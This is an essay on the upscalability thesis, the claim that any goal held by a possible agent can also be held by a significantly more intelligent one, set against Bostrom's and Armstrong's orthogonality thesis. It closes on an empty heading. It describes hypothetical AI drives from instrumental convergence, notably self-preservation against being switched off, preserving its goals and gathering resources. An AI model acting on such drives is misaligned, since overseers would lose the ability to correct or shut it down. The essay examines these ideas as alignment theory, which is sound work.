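# The upscalability thesis: whether a more intelligent agent can always have the same goal as a less intelligent one

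## Intelligence, final goals and the orthogonality thesis

The upscalability thesis is the claim that if an agent with a certain goal is possible, then a significantly more intelligent agent with that goal is possible too. A commenter proposed it in 2012 in the comments on *General purpose intelligence*, a draft paper that Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had posted on the forum LessWrong. The draft defended the orthogonality thesis, a broader and much better-known claim that an agent's intelligence and its ultimate aims can vary independently. The commenter thought the orthogonality thesis was too strong and offered the narrower claim instead. Hardly anyone has used the name "upscalability" since, and most of the relevant arguments appear in discussions of orthogonality.

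The standard statement of the orthogonality thesis comes from *The Superintelligent Will*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012). Bostrom was arguing against the habit of attributing human motives to things that are not human. He borrowed an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Covers of old science fiction magazines showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as if her attractiveness did not depend on the mind looking at her. One could guess that a real alien cared about food, injury or offspring, because it would have evolved, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

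### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom defines "intelligence" as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", or instrumental rationality for short. The definition doesn't require the agent's goals to be sensible. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way except when they fall on a Tuesday, so he will choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be very good at planning and therefore intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, the 2013 published version of his draft, prefers the term "efficiency" and uses "intelligence" only because everyone else does.

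One could define intelligence more richly, so that nobody with a foolish goal counts as intelligent. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page on AI alignment, replies that a machine able to build structures around a star is just as powerful whether or not we call it intelligent. That seems right if the question is what such a machine would do. But the thin definition does make the thesis a smaller claim. A philosopher who thinks wisdom is part of intelligence means something different by the word than Bostrom does, so his argument does not refute their view.

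A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means. The stock example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. It might mine ore, study chemistry and earn money, all as means to more paperclips. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, traces the example to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. Bostrom's other examples are an AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that only wants to calculate the decimals of pi. He thinks it would be easier to create an AI with goals like these than one with human-like values.

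Armstrong uses an informal test for whether a system has a goal. It has one if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. For example, if a system ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. The test is usable, but it cannot distinguish final goals from instrumental ones. A system that accumulates money from every starting point would pass the test for money, even if money were only ever a means to something else.

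### Bostrom's thesis and its qualifications

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have "more or less any final goal". He describes a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents a logically possible agent.

Bostrom uses "possible" in a weak sense. A footnote adds that it might still be hard in practice to give a superintelligent system some chosen goal, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence. AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can pursue only functions of its own sensory input, such as a reward signal, could not easily be reworked to care about diamonds in the world. On Arbital's reading this is not a counterexample, because the thesis requires only that at least one possible agent has the goal. The name has also confused many readers, who, as *a tale of 2 5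 orthogonality theses* complains, take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". That would make the thesis a claim about how often intelligence and particular goals occur together, which Bostrom's statement does not include.

He adds some qualifications. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because these take memory. Storage alone would not be enough, because a motivation may have to affect an agent's decisions to count as the agent's own, and that takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. For example, a robot does not gain a sense of justice from an unread treatise on justice on its hard disk. Finally, an intelligent mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

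Bostrom kept these points in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to the summary in *Superintelligence 9*, a post for an online reading group on the book. One participant in the discussion there illustrated the first point by saying that people can have goals that a cow cannot conceive of.

Bostrom asks his readers not to let the qualifications obscure the main idea. That is reasonable for his purposes, since he cares about superintelligence, and a shortage of memory is a problem for agents of low intelligence. But if he is right about memory and processing, the corner of his graph that combines low intelligence with very complex goals is empty. A mind that wants to be stupid can exist at its point on the graph, but it won't stay there, because it will make itself less intelligent.

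### Why the thesis does not depend on Hume

One worry about the thesis is that intelligence brings knowledge, and some knowledge might change what an agent wants. John Danaher calls this the motivating belief objection in a blog post that the reading group reprinted. If certain true beliefs necessarily motivate anyone who holds them, and more intelligent agents hold more true beliefs, then there are goals that a sufficiently intelligent agent must have and others that it cannot have. The usual candidates for such beliefs are beliefs about moral facts, if there are any.

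The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume would have stopped this argument at its first step. In his view beliefs alone never move anyone to act; there has to be a desire as well. Bostrom accepts the support but maintains that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, and he describes three ways in which it could:

- An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs push it to do.
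- Arbitrarily high intelligence might not involve acquiring the motivating beliefs in the first place.
- It might be possible to build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing inside it works like a belief or a desire, and to point that system at any goal.

Danaher expects a staunch believer in moral facts to reject the idea that desires could override moral beliefs, because the moral beliefs would override the desires instead. He struggles to imagine a system without anything like beliefs or desires. The only suggestion he finds hard to defeat is that intelligence might not bring the relevant beliefs. A commenter in the reading group accused Bostrom of splitting hairs. The commenter argued that we can only measure the strength of a motive against other motives, so a belief that always loses to some desire is very nearly the inert belief that Hume described.

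The commenter has a point about overriding desires. If it holds, Bostrom's argument is independent of Hume mainly because a very intelligent agent might never acquire the motivating beliefs, which the thin definition of intelligence makes plausible. Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. An agent could lack the faculty needed to understand them and still plan flawlessly.

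### Utility functions and instrumental convergence

Decision theorists standardly represent what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. To find the expected utility of an act, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability given the act and adds up the results. The agent then picks the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Her utilities are 5 for being dry but burdened with the umbrella, 0 for being wet, and 10 for being dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, she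 would rank the outcomes in the same order, but she would leave the umbrella, because leaving it would have an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it only 4. A utility function therefore has to represent how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another, as well as which it prefers.

Tarsney notes that expected utility maximisation is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. If engineers built an agent around an explicit utility function, they could replace that function without changing the planning machinery, and the orthogonality thesis would be trivially true of that agent. Armstrong makes this point but does not rely on it, because goals are not a separate component in neural networks, evolved programs or human beings.

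Bostrom pairs the orthogonality thesis with instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would have reason to seek some of the same means, because those means help with almost any goal. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. The paperclip maximiser and the pi calculator could both use more computers, and neither would gain from being switched off. Tarsney reports that the philosophers Gallow and Thorstad doubt the case for treating power as a convergent goal. In his own formal analysis, he finds "at least an element of truth" in that claim, but he also finds that one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they offer without knowing something about its final goals.

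Two items on Bostrom's list matter especially for upscalability: the tendency to seek more intelligence and the tendency to preserve one's goals. An agent with both tendencies is trying to become a more intelligent agent with the same goals, and the upscalability thesis concerns whether such an agent is always possible. Bostrom allows exceptions to both tendencies. An agent that can get good expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and an agent may discard part of its utility function if that part takes a lot of resources to store and is unlikely ever to make a difference.

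### Armstrong's restricted thesis

Armstrong begins his defence with a concession: "The Orthogonality thesis, taken literally, is false." He then removes two kinds of goal from its scope.

Armstrong first excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. The reference can be direct, as when an agent wants to be much less efficient, or indirect, as when it wants to impress people who want it to be much less efficient. An agent with either of these goals would not stay intelligent, and Armstrong finds it hard to see how it could have become intelligent. He also gives a mathematical example, an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement for a more intelligent version of itself. A Gödel statement is a sentence that a given formal system cannot prove if the system is consistent, so what this agent is trying to prove depends on how intelligent it is.

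He also sets aside goals so complex that they cripple the agent. If a goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe, or if the agent needs twenty years (five in the 2012 draft) each time it checks what its goal is, the agent will not function as an intelligent being on any reasonable timescale.

Armstrong asks only which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, not whether an agent's intelligence and goals can change freely over time. He does not argue for the low-intelligence combinations, since it is "always possible to make an agent stupider". His restricted orthogonality thesis is that high-intelligence agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence. For AIs that people could actually build, he makes a weaker claim, that high intelligence "provides extremely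 little constraint" on what final goals an agent could have. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* objects, with some reason, to the move between these formulations. Showing that such agents can exist takes only one example for each goal, but readers can easily take "little constraint" as a claim about what to expect.

The remark about making agents stupider also has a gap. Damaging an agent is easy, but the damaged agent may not keep its old goal. If Bostrom is right about memory and processing power, it sometimes will not when the goal is complex. Armstrong's phrase "feasible complexity" does not solve this problem, because a goal that is feasible for a very capable agent may not be feasible for a much less capable one.

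The same phrase also causes a problem at the high end of intelligence. If a "feasible" goal just means one that some highly intelligent agent could hold, the restricted thesis is true by definition and therefore uninformative. Arbital's page concedes that orthogonality is not literally universal, but maintains that the thesis should be true in practice and not merely because someone defined the problem conveniently. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version, on which nearly every pairing of goal and intelligence is possible in any environment, from a weak one, on which each such pairing is possible in at least one environment. It offers counterexamples only to the strong version. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values outright, arguing that what an evolved organism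 learns depends on what it needs to survive. That is a reason to doubt the separation in animals, but it does not by itself rule out a designed agent whose intelligence and values are separate.

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis admit that some pairings of goal and intelligence are impossible, but the phrase "more or less any" doesn't identify them. A defensible version would have to specify which pairings it covers without dismissing every hard case as not "feasible". The commenter under Armstrong's draft suggested starting with agents that are already possible and asking only whether more intelligent agents could have the same goals.

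## What the upscalability thesis claims

The commenter pointed out that if a goal is a ranking of possible states of the world, there are far more goals than any language could express. The commenter also recalled Bostrom's point that a goal can be too complex for an agent of a given intelligence. The comment concluded that defenders of orthogonality really believe an upscalability thesis: whenever some possible agent A has a goal G, there could also be "a significantly more intelligent A++" with the same goal. The commenter wrote about what "we" are defending, which suggests they were on Armstrong's side and meant this as a friendly amendment.

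The commenter did not specify how much more intelligent A++ has to be, or in what sense A++ has to be possible. It is also unclear whether A++ must be an improved version of A or can be any agent that shares A's goal. The thesis can be true or false depending on how these points are settled.

### Comparison with the orthogonality thesis

The two theses are easiest to compare when "every" and "some" are made explicit. Suppose that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, as Bostrom's graph assumes, and let H(G, n) mean "an agent with final goal G and intelligence n is possible".

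- Orthogonality: for more or less every goal G and more or less every level n, H(G, n).
- Restricted orthogonality: for more or less every goal G that is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence, H(G, n) for some high level n.
- Upscalability: for every goal G and every level n, if H(G, n), then H(G, m) for some level m significantly higher than n.

If there is always a higher level of intelligence, then orthogonality, the claim that every goal can go with every level of intelligence, implies upscalability. The reverse does not hold. In a universe where paperclips were the only thing any mind could want, and paperclip maximisers could have any level of intelligence, orthogonality would be false but upscalability would be true. A more intelligent agent could always have the one possible goal, and upscalability would have no implications for other goals because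 no possible agent would have them.

This is an advantage over the word "feasible" in the restricted thesis, because nobody has to decide in advance which goals are feasible. It is enough to find one possible agent with the goal, and humans are the obvious place to look. Armstrong argues in his draft that if a single person has ever had a goal, however strange, then people able to build human-level AI could build one with that goal. His examples include religious saints, serial killers, firefighters and conceptual artists. One commenter objected that some of these are not really final goals, since some serial killers dislike their compulsion. Armstrong replied that he was making an existence argument, so it didn't matter if some people failed to be examples. He was right about the logic, since one person who wants G for its own sake is enough to bring G within the scope of upscalability.

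In another respect, upscalability is the bolder claim. Bostrom hedged with "more or less any", but the commenter did not, so a single goal that fails to scale up would refute the thesis. There are so many goals that it would be surprising if all of them scaled up. Armstrong weakened a similar claim between draft and publication. In the draft's abstract, he claimed that if humans can build human-level AIs, they can build them "with any goal", but in the published abstract he claimed only "an extremely broad spectrum" of goals. The commenter also left out Armstrong's exclusion of goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. An unintelligent person might want to stay unintelligent, and upscalability, taken literally, implies that a highly intelligent agent could have the same goal. A careful defender of upscalability would restore both Bostrom's hedge and Armstrong's exclusion.

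The order of the quantifiers also matters, as a commenter noted under *Orthogonality is expensive*, a link post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The linked post described orthogonality as the assumption that one can cleanly separate an AI's goals from its core intelligence, which implies that one intelligent core works with every goal. The commenter understood the thesis as the claim that for any goal, there is some possible AI that would try to achieve it, so each goal might need its own design. Upscalability as stated has this weaker form. A++ can be completely different from A internally, and a defender does not have to show that anyone could extract A's goal and give it to a better planner.

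### Repeating the step

Applying the thesis once only shows that a somewhat more intelligent agent can have the same goal. Suppose that a person with goal G is at intelligence level 1 and that superintelligence starts at level 10. Upscaling the person might give an agent with G at level 1.5. The thesis then applies to that agent, to the next one, and so on. Upscalability, together with the fact that somebody has G, might therefore show that a superintelligent agent with G is possible.

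Whether repeated steps lead to every level of intelligence depends on the size of the steps. If each step gains half as much as the one before, the levels could be 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. After k steps the level is 2 − (1/2)^k, which is always less than 2. Every agent in this series has a more intelligent successor with the same goal, but no agent with G reaches level 2, let alone level 10. Someone who thinks that all superintelligent agents would share a single goal could therefore accept upscalability in this form.

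"Significantly" therefore has to mean "by at least some fixed amount". If every step gains at least 0.5, 18 steps are enough to get from level 1 to level 10. A fixed percentage would also work. If every step gains at least 10%, 25 steps are enough.

Intelligence has no agreed unit, so someone could relabel levels 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on as levels 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every step would then gain exactly one unit, although the agents would be the same and would still never reach the old level 2. This is possible only because the new scale has no finite number for an agent at the old level 2. To rule this out, the scale must give a finite number to every possible agent. On any such scale, steps of a fixed minimum size eventually overtake any given agent.

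### The ceiling

Physics may well limit how intelligent an agent can be. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so they take longer to pass between the parts of a larger machine, and the matter and energy within reach may be finite. If there is a highest possible level of intelligence, an agent just below it has no significantly more intelligent counterpart, whatever its goal is.

There may be a limit to intelligence even without physical constraints. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises a reward signal, and no real computer could run it. In his draft, Armstrong described it as in theory more successful at reaching its goals than any other agent, give or take a constant. A commenter pointed out that AIXI is optimal only for goals defined over its own sensory data, and only if it has unlimited computing power and its initial assumptions suit the world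 it is in. Even with those corrections, no agent could be significantly more intelligent than AIXI and have the same goal, if the goal is of that kind.

None of this counts against the idea behind upscalability, because a limit that applies to every agent does not depend on what the agents want. The thesis only needs to be stated more carefully. Suppose an agent with goal G is possible, and its level is more than d below the highest level any agent could reach, where d is the minimum step. Then an agent with goal G that is more intelligent by at least d is also possible. Applying this repeatedly shows that an agent with goal G can exist within d of the general limit. To refute the thesis, a critic would have to find a goal with its own ceiling, well below the limit for agents in general.

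Another commenter under the draft suggested how a goal might have such a ceiling. A very capable AI would have to consist of many nodes with delays between them, and some values might not let the nodes cooperate, so the AI would break up into "some sort of war between modules". The commenter did not give an example of such values. This is easiest to imagine with selfish goals, where each node might take itself to be the one whose survival counts. It is hard to see why the nodes of a paperclip maximiser would fight, since they would all want the same paperclips.

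A more mundane problem is that storing a goal takes memory. Suppose physics limits a machine to 100 units of memory. An agent whose goal fits in one unit has 99 left for everything else, and an agent whose goal takes five has 95. The second agent's intelligence ceiling is probably a little lower, but a sensible choice of d would make the difference too small to matter. If the goal takes 90 units, no sensible choice of d will help, and the thesis probably fails for that goal.

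### Making an agent less intelligent

The unrestricted orthogonality thesis covers low intelligence as well as high. Armstrong's remark that one can always make an agent stupider covers the low end only if the stupider agent still has the same goal. He therefore needs a converse of upscalability, that if an agent with goal G is possible, then an agent with goal G is possible at any lower level of intelligence. This claim has no established name, so we will call it "downscalability".

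Suppose a robot librarian's only final goal is to keep a library in the order its founder laid down in a thousand-page rulebook. Its owners could make it less intelligent in many ways without changing this goal. They could halve its processing speed, erase what it knows about chemistry, or make it act at random one time in twenty. In the last case, it would still be trying to follow the rulebook the rest of the time.

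But suppose they remove memory until only ten pages of the rulebook fit. The robot might then shelve everything by the author's surname, so it would still have a goal, but not the founder's. Or suppose they leave the whole rulebook in storage and remove the processing power the robot needs to consult it. The rulebook then has no more effect on the robot's decisions than the unread treatise on justice in Bostrom's example. The robot also fails Armstrong's test for having the founder's goal, since it no longer brings about the founder's order.

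Armstrong's remark is therefore true of many modest reductions in capacity, but a complex goal requires some minimum capacity, and an agent reduced below that level no longer has the goal. This doesn't affect his restricted thesis, which is only about highly intelligent agents, but he can't use that thesis to establish the rest of Bostrom's graph, which covers less intelligent ones.

Upscalability avoids this problem because it starts from an agent that already has the goal, and so has enough memory and processing power for it. A more intelligent agent could have less memory if it used better methods, but the thesis requires only one suitable A++, so a defender can pick one with at least as much memory as A. A cow may be unable to hold many human goals, but that is irrelevant to whether something more intelligent than a human could hold them.

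On Bostrom's graph, one could mark every level of intelligence at which an agent could have a particular goal. If orthogonality is true, the marks for nearly every goal cover the whole range. If only upscalability is true, some goals have no marks and others have marks that start partway up, but once the marks start, they continue to the top or close to it.

### What "possible" means

An agent is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. Bostrom uses "possible" in this sense in his footnote, and AIXI presumably qualifies. An agent is physically possible if it could exist in our universe, whether or not anybody could make it. Armstrong distinguishes these two senses. After discussing AIXI, he turns to agents that "could actually exist in our world", and says he still doesn't require that humans be able to build them.

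He then claims that if humans could construct superintelligent AIs at all, we could construct them with more or less any goal, subject to the usual exclusions. It matters who the builder is. His thought experiments include a human society with a million years to work on the problem and a being with arbitrarily high intelligence and resources. Either might succeed in giving an AI a goal that a real laboratory could not.

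In a comment on Armstrong's *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence* (2012), LessWrong contributor Wei Dai described how an agent could be physically possible but impossible to build in practice. In this scenario, the only practical ways to make a superintelligence are evolutionary methods, or uploading the smartest humans and letting them modify themselves, and every attempt to build a general-purpose planner fails unless the builder is already superintelligent. These methods might severely limit the goals that the first superintelligences could have, even though minds with other goals could exist. Wei Dai also asked whom the defenders of mere possibility were arguing against, and whether any AI researcher denied that possibility. A note in Armstrong's draft partly answers this by explaining that he was writing mainly for philosophers.

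One can also read upscalability as a claim about a single agent over time: an agent with goal G could become significantly more intelligent and still have G. The label "A++" suggests this reading, since it looks like the name of an upgrade. The comment after the upscalability comment in the thread shows why the difference matters by distinguishing two ways of denying orthogonality. The first is to claim that no efficient real-world agent could have G. The second is to claim that efficient agents with G are "value-unstable", so that if their values can drift at all, they soon drift away from G and towards the right goals. If the second claim is true, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could exist, but an ordinary one would be unlikely to become superintelligent without losing interest in paperclips.

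The commenter thought the weaker denial was enough for practical purposes, because it would mean that only a deliberate attempt could produce a dangerous AI. That follows only if the drift leads to good goals. Armstrong asks in the draft why accidents and faulty implementation should push an AI towards a few particular goals rather than any of many. He replied to the comment with a promise to see whether he could work value drift into his argument.

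Armstrong's draft also contains a "Bayesian Orthogonality thesis", which is about what is possible as far as anyone knows. He argues that until we know how people will build superintelligent AI, we can rule out almost no goals for it. He expected this thesis to have "pretty much collapsed" by the eve of the first AIs, when it would be clearer which goals designers wanted and could implement. A commenter objected that a Bayesian should assign probabilities instead of listing possibilities, and Armstrong agreed to restructure the section. Upscalability instead concerns whether a more intelligent agent with goal G is physically possible, which doesn't depend on how much people know about AI.

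For orthogonality, the senses of "possible" can be ordered by strength: an agent that someone could build is physically possible, and a physically possible agent is logically possible. The logical and physical versions of upscalability do not imply each other, because "possible" occurs twice in the thesis. For example, the logical version may well apply to a goal whose description would not fit into the observable universe, but the physical version does not, because no physical agent could have that goal to begin with.

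Keeping the starting point fixed avoids this. Let A be an agent that someone could build, with goal G. There are then four possible claims, from weakest to strongest: that a significantly more intelligent agent with G is logically possible, that it is physically possible, that someone could build it, and that A itself could grow into it with G intact. Each claim implies the weaker ones but not the stronger ones. For example, if A could grow into such an agent, then someone could get one by building A and letting it grow. But AIXI is logically possible and not physically possible, Wei Dai's scenario contains physically possible agents that nobody is able to build, and someone might manage to build a superintelligent paperclip maximiser from scratch even if every less intelligent one lost its goal as it became more intelligent.

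## Goals too complex for an agent to hold

The commenter who proposed upscalability began by arguing that there are far more preference orderings over states of the world than any language could express. The commenter does not explain how limits on what a language can express would limit what an agent can want.

### Counting the goals

Suppose there are infinitely many states of the world, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. An agent might prefer states 1 and 2 to all later ones, states 3 and 4 to all those after them, and so on, and within each pair it could prefer either state. Each combination of these choices gives a different order of preference, which can be written as an endless string of 0s and 1s, with one digit per pair. In 1891 Georg Cantor proved that no list, even an infinite one, can contain every such string. For any list, some string differs from the first entry in its first digit,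 from the second entry in its second digit, and so on, so it is not on the list. Mathematicians call a collection uncountable if even an infinite list cannot contain all of it.

Every description is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, so all descriptions can be put on one list, starting with the strings of length one, then those of length two, and so on. Since each description picks out at most one order of preference, almost all orders have no description in any given language.

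A physical agent has a finite number of parts, so it has a finite description unless those parts can store infinitely precise quantities. That description would also identify the agent's goal, as whatever this agent prefers. An agent with a finite description therefore cannot have a goal that has no finite description, although it can have a goal without describing it.

This restriction applies equally to a beetle and a superintelligence, so it does not establish whether intelligent agents can have goals that unintelligent ones cannot, though it does refute orthogonality if one takes "any goal" literally. Uncountability is also less serious than it can sound. If goals are utility functions, there are uncountably many of them even with only three states, because the middle state's utility can be any number between 0 and 1. An agent that rounded this number to three decimal places would make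 the same choices in nearly every case.

If there are only ten states, they can be ranked without ties in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and n bits can distinguish 2^n possibilities, so identifying an arbitrary ranking takes about 22 bits. Naming one of the ten states as a target takes only about 3.3 bits.

A world described by 20 yes-or-no facts has 2^20 states, or a little over a million. Naming one of them takes 20 bits. Storing an arbitrary ranking of N states takes roughly N × (log₂N − 1.44) bits when N is large, which comes to about 19.5 million bits here, or 2.4 megabytes. A phone could store that easily, but each extra fact slightly more than doubles the size of the ranking, while adding only one bit to what it takes to name a state.

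### Why most rankings have no shortcut

An agent might be able to store a ranking as a short rule instead of item by item. If the states are numbered and the agent prefers lower numbers, for example, a one-line rule gives the whole ranking. The standard measure of how much a ranking can be compressed in this way is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

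Most rankings can't be produced by a short program, because there are far fewer short programs than rankings. There are two programs of one bit, four of two bits, eight of three bits and so on, for a total of 4,094 programs of 11 bits or fewer. Each produces at most one ranking, so at most 4,094 of the 3,628,800 rankings of ten states, about one in 900, have a description half the usual length or shorter. In the world with 20 facts, where a ranking usually takes 19.5 million bits, fewer than one ranking in a million has a program even 21 bits shorter than that.

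The choice of programming language affects the exact lengths only slightly. A program written for one language will run in another with an interpreter in front of it, and the interpreter is the same length for every program. That added length would matter for a ranking of ten states but is negligible for one that takes millions of bits.

*The Obliqueness Thesis*, a LessWrong post critical of orthogonality, applies this kind of measure to whole agents. Arbital states a strong form of orthogonality, on which creating an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. According to the post, this implies that the agent's code is about as complex as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal, plus a constant. The post also suggests that some goals may be too complex for less intelligent agents to represent well.

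### Storing, checking, understanding and achieving a goal

A goal can be hard for an agent for reasons besides its length. The agent may be unable to store the goal, check it, understand it or find actions that serve it, and these difficulties can occur separately.

Armstrong's example of a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe is too large to store. A ranking of possible worlds can be that large even for fairly simple worlds. An agent that stored one bit in every atom of five Earth-sized planets could hold an arbitrary ranking of worlds described by at most about 160 yes-or-no facts.

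His other example, a goal that takes the agent twenty years to check each time, need not be long. Suppose an agent wants the world to contain more red things if the 10^30th decimal digit of pi is even, and more blue things if it is odd. The agent could remember this goal and still not know whether to make more red things or more blue things, because that digit is far beyond any that anyone has computed. Kolmogorov complexity does not capture this problem, because it measures a program's length, not its running time.

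An agent may also need to check whether an outcome satisfies its goal. In his draft, Armstrong claims that designers could combine algorithms to make an AI with any "easily checkable" goal. One component would measure progress towards the goal and punish or erase the rest of the AI if there was none. This component wouldn't have to be very intelligent, but it would have to recognise success. That is straightforward if the goal is to fill a warehouse with boxes, but the design does not work as it stands if the goal is to write a novel that people will still love in two hundred years.

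Some agents lack the concepts that a goal involves. In the comments on *the obliqueness thesis*, a reader asked why a limited agent's goals should have to be computationally tractable, since people often have goals they can't achieve. The post's author conceded that this requirement might be too narrow, and gave the different example of animals that can't do mathematics and so won't value mathematical beauty as mathematicians do. The reader replied that this example was about understanding a goal rather than working out how to achieve it. The distinction is a good one. More storage would not help such an animal, because it could store Euclid's proofs and still have no preference for the elegant ones.

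Finally, an agent may understand its goal but not know how to achieve it. Arbital's example uses SHA512, a standard function that turns any file into a random-looking string of 512 bits, called a hash. The goal is to make the hash of a digitised record of the universe's quantum state equal 0 as often as possible. We could not do this even if we were paid to. A simpler goal of the same kind is to find a file whose hash is 512 zeros. This goal can be stated in one line, programmers already understand the concepts, and checking any particular file takes a fraction of a second. But nobody knows a method much better than trial and error, which would take around 10^154 attempts.

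An agent can still have a goal like this. Mathematicians wanted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years before anyone found one. In a footnote to his published paper, Armstrong maintains that an agent can even have a logically impossible goal, such as disproving a basic rule of inference within classical logic. The agent would soon realise that this means proving classical logic inconsistent, which he says mathematicians have occasionally attempted.

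He seems right about this, although the case does not fit his informal test for having a goal, because an agent with an impossible goal never reaches the outcome it wants. One would have to look at its efforts instead, since it ends up searching for the same proof wherever it starts. If that is enough to count as having the goal, then an agent can have a goal it cannot achieve, and only problems with storing, checking or understanding a goal can prevent an agent from having it.

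### Goals with short descriptions

The goals that people discuss are simpler than typical rankings. A preference for more paperclips over fewer ranks every state of the world, with ties. However many states there are, a program could produce this ranking by using a single definition of a paperclip to count the paperclips in each state, then comparing the totals.

A typical ranking of a million states is a list in random order. Moving one teaspoon might take the world from near the top of the list to near the bottom, for no reason. Orthogonality would lose little of interest if agents could not have most such goals. Also, no one can use the counting argument to give an example of a goal that has no description, because identifying the goal would mean describing it.

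Some goals are more complex than their short descriptions suggest, though. Armstrong points out in his draft that one can translate many systems of moral rules into a utility function that gives 1 if the agent always makes the correct decision and 0 otherwise. This function looks very simple because it has only two values, but the agent can't use it without knowing which decisions are correct, and that could require an entire moral code.

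A goal also probably doesn't have to be a complete ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theorists usually assume completeness, meaning that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. In many everyday cases, however, we neither have nor need complete preferences. Someone choosing one of five cakes only has to know which she likes best. Naming her favourite takes 2.3 bits, while ranking all five takes 6.9.

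Allowing incomplete preferences increases the number of possible goals. Ten states can be ordered in about 6.6 trillion ways if some pairs may stay unranked, compared with 3.6 million complete strict rankings. But it also lets an agent with very little memory have a goal, as long as the goal leaves most pairs unranked.

Humans are the most convenient starting points for upscaling, but a commenter on Armstrong's draft doubted that people have goals at all, in the sense of a preference order over a well-defined set of possibilities. On this view, we have tendencies to behave in certain ways, and values that we express in unclear language. If a goal has to be a complete ranking, perhaps no human has ever had one, and we could not use a human to show that any goal scales up. A defender of upscalability should therefore use "goal" more loosely, so that wanting to cure malaria counts, though this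 makes it harder to say when two agents have the same goal.

Language might restrict an agent's goals more than memory does. In *Decision making and language* (2000), the economist Ariel Rubinstein argues that because people often deliberate in words, their language restricts the preferences they can have. For example, a wine buyer can follow the rule "choose the cheapest bottle, and if two cost the same, the older one". She could not state a random ranking of a thousand bottles as a rule like this, although a small computer could store it. Rubinstein's point applies best to deliberate choices, since people can reliably prefer one piece of music to another without being able to state any rule.

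### Goals held by pointer

An agent can sometimes have a goal without storing the goal's content. "Do what my maker wants" is five words long, however complicated the maker's wishes are. We can call such a goal a pointer, after the programming term for data that gives the location of other data.

Armstrong's draft describes several goals too complex for an agent to hold. A person held at gunpoint may put great effort into the details of whatever the gunman orders, without becoming any more intelligent. The victim obeys only to stay alive. Armstrong proposes combining the gunman and the victim into one AI, so that the gunman's aims become the final goals of the whole system. He also describes an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to frustrate another agent's plans. It need not contain a copy of those plans, as long as it can find out what they are.

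With a pointer, a robot can act on a ranking far too large for it to store, provided that its maker is there to answer questions. Suppose she has an arbitrary ranking of the million or so states in the world with 20 facts. Storing the ranking would take 19.5 million bits, more than her robot can hold, but the robot can bring about only eight of the states today. It can ask her which of two states she prefers, then ask her to compare that one with the next, and so on, finding her favourite of the eight after seven questions.

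The pointer does not avoid Cantor's argument, because there are only countably many pointers and, in any particular world, each leads to at most one ranking. The content it points to also has to exist somewhere, or at least be possible to work out. Armstrong's anti-agent would keep opposing an enemy who had died or had never existed, so it might have to infer the enemy's plans from very little. Another commenter under the draft gave "Figure out the right goal to have" as an example of a goal, but nobody currently knows how to follow that pointer, if it leads anywhere.

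An agent with a pointer to a goal may not have that goal, even if it can follow the pointer perfectly. Suppose the maker wants her orchard pruned according to an 800-page manual. One robot stores the manual and aims to follow it. Another aims to do what the maker wants, and asks her before each cut. They might cut exactly the same branches. But if she decided to replace the orchard with a car park, the second robot would start felling trees and the first would go on pruning. So the second robot's goal was always to obey her, and it never had the goal of pruning by the manual.

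Suppose she goes away and the second robot can't predict her wishes. It still has the goal of obeying her if it tries to contact her or studies her past instructions. If it doesn't know what a maker or a wish is, it doesn't have that goal, even though the five words are in its memory. A pointer therefore reduces what an agent has to store, but the agent still has to understand what the pointer refers to and have some way of looking for it.

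### More intelligent agents can hold more goals

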